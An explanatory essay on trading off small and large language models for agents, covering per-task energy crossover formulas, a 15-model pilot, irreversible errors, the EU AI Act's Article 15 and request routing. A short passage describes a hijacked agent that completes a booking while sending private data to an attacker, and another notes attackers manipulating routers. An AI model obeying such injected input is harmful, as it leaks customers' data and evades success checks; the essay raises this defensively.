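Translators of confidential documents often can't send them to an outside service. *How Small Can You Go?* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested five models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on a MacBook Pro with 24 GB of memory. Each model judged whether a German translation changed the meaning of an English sentence. The researchers scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guesses.

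After fine-tuning, Gemma 3-1B scored 0.77 on the newest of three test sets and Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.88. If each model's errors were evenly divided between the two labels, Gemma would get 11 or 12 sentences in a hundred wrong and Qwen about 6. But Gemma took 0.25 seconds per sentence and Qwen took 2.42. Gemma is therefore the better choice for a tool that has to flag errors within a second, while the translator is typing, but Qwen would be better for checking a finished document overnight.

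Memory is a less clear-cut limit here. Qwen's memory use peaked at 6.41 GB and Gemma's at 3.72 GB, but both were measured with batches of 16 sentences. Qwen's weights take up only 3.4 GB at two bytes each, so it might fit in 4 GB if run on one sentence at a time.

The size of Qwen's lead is also uncertain, because Gemma's published scores are inconsistent. The test set has 500 faulty and 500 sound translations. Gemma's F1 score of 0.98 for faulty translations means it made at most about 20 mistakes in total, but its F1 score of 0.81 for sound ones means it made at least about 160. Neither F1 score fits Gemma's overall score of 0.77.

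Limiting a model's size reduces accuracy less when the task is narrow and the company has examples to train on. Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, fine-tuned small models to identify relations in text, such as who works for whom. Their best model under a billion parameters averaged 0.83 on general text, against 0.69 for GPT-5.4, which had only brief instructions. They don't conclude that small models are inherently better, because GPT-5.4 wasn't fine-tuned for the task. An older RoBERTa classifier that was fine-tuned for it also beat GPT-5.4. Sorting messages into four categories is a similarly narrow task.

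Even so, the best model that fits may fall below the company's minimum for accuracy or robustness. The company then has to give it a smaller job or do without it. Such a shortfall is more likely on small devices, which often can't run a separate guard either.

### The cost of a completed task

When the limit is only a budget, the model that is cheapest per call may not be the cheapest overall. An agent may call a model dozens of times to complete one task, and a single wrong step can spoil the result. Siraj and Barbati therefore count the resources used per completed task, including failed attempts.

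Suppose a task has L steps. The smaller model uses one unit of energy per step and gets each step right with probability p. If the steps are independent and all of them must be right, an attempt succeeds with probability p^L, so the agent needs 1 / p^L attempts on average. The larger model uses k units per step and gets each step right with probability q. The energy per completed task is then

L / p^L for the smaller model and kL / q^L for the larger one

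The larger model uses less when (q / p)^L is greater than k, which means

L > ln(k) / ln(q / p)

Suppose the larger model uses 10 times as much energy per attempt (k = 10), and the smaller and larger models complete each step with probabilities p = 0.95 and q = 0.99. On a 20-step task, the smaller model needs 2.8 attempts on average and the larger one 1.2, but the smaller one still uses less than a quarter of the energy. The two use the same amount at about 56 steps. On longer tasks, the smaller model uses more because it fails more often.

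The formula also works for two architectures of the same size. If an efficient design saves 20 percent per step (k = 1.25) but gets 98.5 percent of steps right instead of 99, its saving disappears after about 44 steps. At 98.9 percent, the saving would last for about 220 steps. A test with 300 questions has a standard error of about 0.6 points at these accuracies, so the company could not use it to distinguish between the two cases.

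The value of k can differ for energy, money and time, so the crossover can differ too. Between the earliest and latest crossovers, neither model is better on every resource, so the company has to decide which resource matters most.

### The pilot with 15 models

Siraj and Barbati tested the formula on 15 open-weight models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. In one simulated job, the agent kept the running total of an order. In the other, it changed a customer's orders through tool calls and had to remember the earlier changes. Each model worked through 15 conversations of 150 steps for each job, and a program checked every step. The researchers ran all the models on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, so the largest model must have been quantized to about 4 bits.

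The table gives the energy per completed task in the tool-calling job, in kilojoules, for three of the models.

| Model | Steps correct | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 91.5% | 0.2 | 1.5 | No run succeeded |
| Ministral 3 8B | 97.0% | 0.6 | 1.8 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 98.8% | 2.0 | 4.2 | 12.2 |

The smallest of these models used a tenth of the largest one's energy on 10-step tasks, but it couldn't complete any 50-step task. Beyond about 50 to 60 steps, the largest model used the least energy of all 15.

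Smaller models kept their advantage for longer in the easier task of totalling an order. At 20 steps, Llama 3.2 3B used 0.39 kJ per completed task and the 27-billion-parameter model used 4.2 kJ. At 100 steps, Qwen3 1.7B used 39 kJ, almost four times the 10.4 kJ of Qwen3 8B. The number of steps at which a larger model starts to use less energy on one kind of task is therefore a poor guide to where that happens on another.

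The researchers observed 88 energy crossovers across both jobs. In 72 of them, the formula's prediction fell within the 95 percent confidence interval of the observed crossover. This is encouraging, but some intervals are very wide, such as the one for Ministral 3 8B and the largest model, which runs from 23 to 88 steps. The researchers also estimated the step reliabilities from the same runs as the crossovers, so the pilot shows that the formula describes these data but not that it can predict new results.

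### When reliability changes and retries cost something

The formula assumes that a model is equally reliable at every step. In the pilot's order job, this was roughly true of the most reliable models. But several mid-sized models made their errors later than expected, so their success rates differed from the formula's predictions by 30 to 45 percentage points at some lengths. In other agents, an early mistake that stays in the conversation may make later mistakes more likely.

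When reliability varies, two models can also switch rank more than once. Of 188 comparisons of energy or time, 129 had one crossover, 48 had several and 11 had none within 150 steps. Most of the repeated crossovers were between nearly equal models, where the choice mattered little, or came in the first few steps.

Energy per step also changed over 150 steps, growing by up to about four times for the smallest models but by a quarter or less for the largest. The key-value cache probably explains much of this, since it grows at every step and is large relative to a small model's weights, but the pilot did not isolate its effect. A small fixed-state model might avoid most of this growth and keep its energy advantage on longer tasks, if it remembered the earlier steps equally well.

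The assumption of free retries is harder to accept. The researchers never retried a failed task, and they ran the models at temperature zero, a setting at which a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same input. A second attempt would probably have failed in the same place. The company might instead give each failed task to the larger model. In the 20-step example, this would save about 31 percent of the energy compared with using the larger model for every task, assuming the failed tasks were no harder for it than the rest. With free, independent retries, the smaller model would save 77 percent.

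A person or program also has to detect failed attempts. If checking each attempt costs as much as 50 of the smaller model's steps, the crossover falls from 56 steps to about 39. If a program can stop an attempt at the first wrong step at no cost, the crossover rises to about 81.

### Errors that nobody can undo

Retrying does not help if the first attempt has already paid the wrong person. If the task must succeed on the first attempt 90 percent of the time, a model that gets each step right with probability p can handle at most ln(0.9) / ln(p) steps. That is 2 steps when p is 95 percent and 10 when p is 99 percent.

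In the pilot's order job, the limit was about 9 steps for Llama 3.2 3B, 52 for Qwen3 8B and 230 for the largest model. Only the largest model qualified between about 112 and 230 steps, although it was never the most efficient within 150 steps when retries were free. In the tool-calling job, no model qualified beyond about 9 steps, so a larger budget would not have helped unless it had paid for a model outside the test.

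Even on short tasks, the harm from failures can far exceed any saving in compute. Suppose a refund takes five steps and one in ten failed attempts pays out $20 by mistake. The expected loss per task is about 45 cents with the smaller model, which gets 95 percent of steps right, and 10 cents with the larger one, which gets 99 percent right. At 500 tokens per step and $0.42 per million tokens, the smaller model would cost a tenth of a cent per task. The larger model would cost about one cent even at ten times that price.

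The formula is least reliable when outsiders can write to the model's input. Step reliability is an average over ordinary steps, but an attacker looks for the step most likely to fail. Retries also give the attacker more chances. If the agent reads a hostile message on every attempt, the smaller model in the 20-step example reads it 2.8 times on average and the larger one 1.2 times. A hijacked agent might change the customer's booking correctly but also send private data to the attacker, and a check of the booking would count the task as a success.

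Siraj and Barbati did not measure performance on hostile input, so the company would have to base its minimum robustness standard on its own attack tests. If only a model above its budget passes, the company should raise the budget or remove the agent's access to refunds.

### What Article 15 requires

For some systems, the law also sets a minimum. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which generally include software that screens job applications but probably not software that sorts customer messages. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their life. They must also resist outsiders' attempts to exploit their weaknesses, with measures against adversarial examples where appropriate.

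Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical threshold and does not mention the provider's budget. It requires providers to state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15.

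The requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Most systems on the market before those dates will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing the model with a cheaper architecture could count as such a change, so a company planning a switch should check this before the relevant date.

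### Sending each request to a suitable model

A company doesn't have to use one model for everything. A router can send easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large model. If a share h of requests goes to the large model, which costs k times as much per request, the bill as a fraction of the cost of always using the large model is

h + (1 − h) / k

plus the cost of the router. As *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points out, the price ratio limits the saving, which shrinks as the share of hard requests grows.

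*A Multi-Criteria Decision Framework for Enterprise LLM Routing* (Nowak, 2026) measured the saving on 500 business prompts. A small model, GPT-5-nano, scored each prompt on seven criteria, including the accuracy required and the business risk of an error. The router then sent 62 percent of prompts to GPT-4o-mini and 38 percent to GPT-5.

| Strategy | Answers good enough to use | Cost of 500 prompts |
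|---|---|---|
| Always GPT-4o-mini | 86.8% | $0.08 |
| Router | 94.4% | $1.29 |
| Always GPT-5 | 94.6% | $2.06 |

The router cut the cost by 37.4 percent compared with always using GPT-5 and produced only one fewer usable answer. The formula predicts a saving of almost 60 percent. The router's own cost explains part of the difference, and the prompts sent to GPT-5 may also have needed longer answers.

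These results have some weaknesses. Language models judged whether the answers were good enough, and the three judging profiles agreed only moderately. The rule that sent risky prompts to GPT-5 relied partly on risk labels already in the dataset, which a live system would have to infer. A simpler rule based on keywords and risk categories reached 93.4 percent, and its difference from the full router was not statistically significant. Routing was slower on average than using either model alone. It saved about 0.15 cents per prompt, so it would take many prompts to pay for building and maintaining the router.

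Sometimes a router adds nothing. *Routing Beyond Task Categories* (2026) tested two routers on biology questions. At two of the accuracy targets, both routers sent all 120 held-out questions to Claude Haiku, so using Haiku for every question would have worked as well without a router.

Routing mistakes can also cancel the saving. *Evaluating Small Language Models for Front-Door Routing* (2026) defines a break-even accuracy for the router, below which redoing bad answers costs more than routing saves. If the router is free and the large model redoes every bad answer, trying the small model first saves money as long as it gets less than 1 − 1/k of the answers wrong, where k is the large model's cost divided by the small model's. This limit is 90 percent when the large model costs ten times as much, but only 50 percent when it costs twice as much. The calculation assumes that someone notices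 the bad answers.

*RerouteGuard* (2026) found that attackers can also manipulate the router by wording requests so that they go to the expensive model, which raises the bill, or to the weak one, which lowers the quality. For refunds, the company could choose the model based on the amount of money involved, which it can look up in its own records.

### Whether small models are enough for most agents

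*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich et al., 2025) argues that small models can handle most of the tasks in agents. It defines a small model as one that runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device. In 2025, most models under 10 billion parameters met that definition.

They argue that most of an agent's calls to a model are narrow and repetitive, such as filling in the fields of a tool call, so a general model's breadth mostly goes unused. Software that reads the output needs one exact format, which a developer can teach a small model in a few GPU-hours. The agent's own logs can supply the training examples. They estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion. They still recommend calling a large model occasionally, for open conversation or general reasoning.

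They also cite small models that matched or beat much larger ones. The 8-billion-parameter xLAM-2-8B beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at tool calling, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-H hybrids, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter transformers at following instructions and writing code. The large models in these comparisons are now old, so small models that did as well may still be less reliable than current large ones. Critics also argue that large models understand language better than small ones of the same generation.

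Another objection, supported by *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent research, is that skill at subtasks does not reliably add up to success on a whole task. The review also concludes that performance falls disproportionately as tasks get longer. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives the example of a robot agent that reliably moves one block but fails completely when the task needs three moves in a row. *CAST* (2026) describes how wrong tool calls build up over a conversation until the agent can't recover. These problems affect large models too, so they are an argument for reliability in general more than for size. *Beyond the Leaderboard* does find real progress on single tool calls and narrow coding tasks, the kind of work Belcak and colleagues have in mind.

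*AgenticQwen* (2026) has evidence both for and against using small models. They performed well at industrial tool use, but open-ended tasks remained difficult, and some searches needed more text than the paper's 8- and 30-billion-parameter models could take in.

In the pilot, neither always using the largest model nor always using the smallest worked well. On 20-step order tasks, always using the largest model took about 11 times as much energy as the best choice. The smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, completed no order task longer than 32 steps. Siraj and Barbati conclude that Belcak and colleagues' claim is about the cost per call, and that it holds for short tasks but not for tasks beyond the crossover length.

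Much of the disagreement depends on how often the system can check its work. Suppose the two models from the earlier example, with 95 and 99 percent reliability per step, each attempt a 100-step task. If the system can check the work only at the end, the smaller model uses about 16,900 units of energy per completed task and the larger one about 2,700. If a program can check the work after every ten steps and repeat only the failed part, the smaller model uses about 170 units and the larger one about 1,100, not counting the checks. A company that can divide its agent's work this way has good reason to use a small model, as long as a failed part does no lasting harm.
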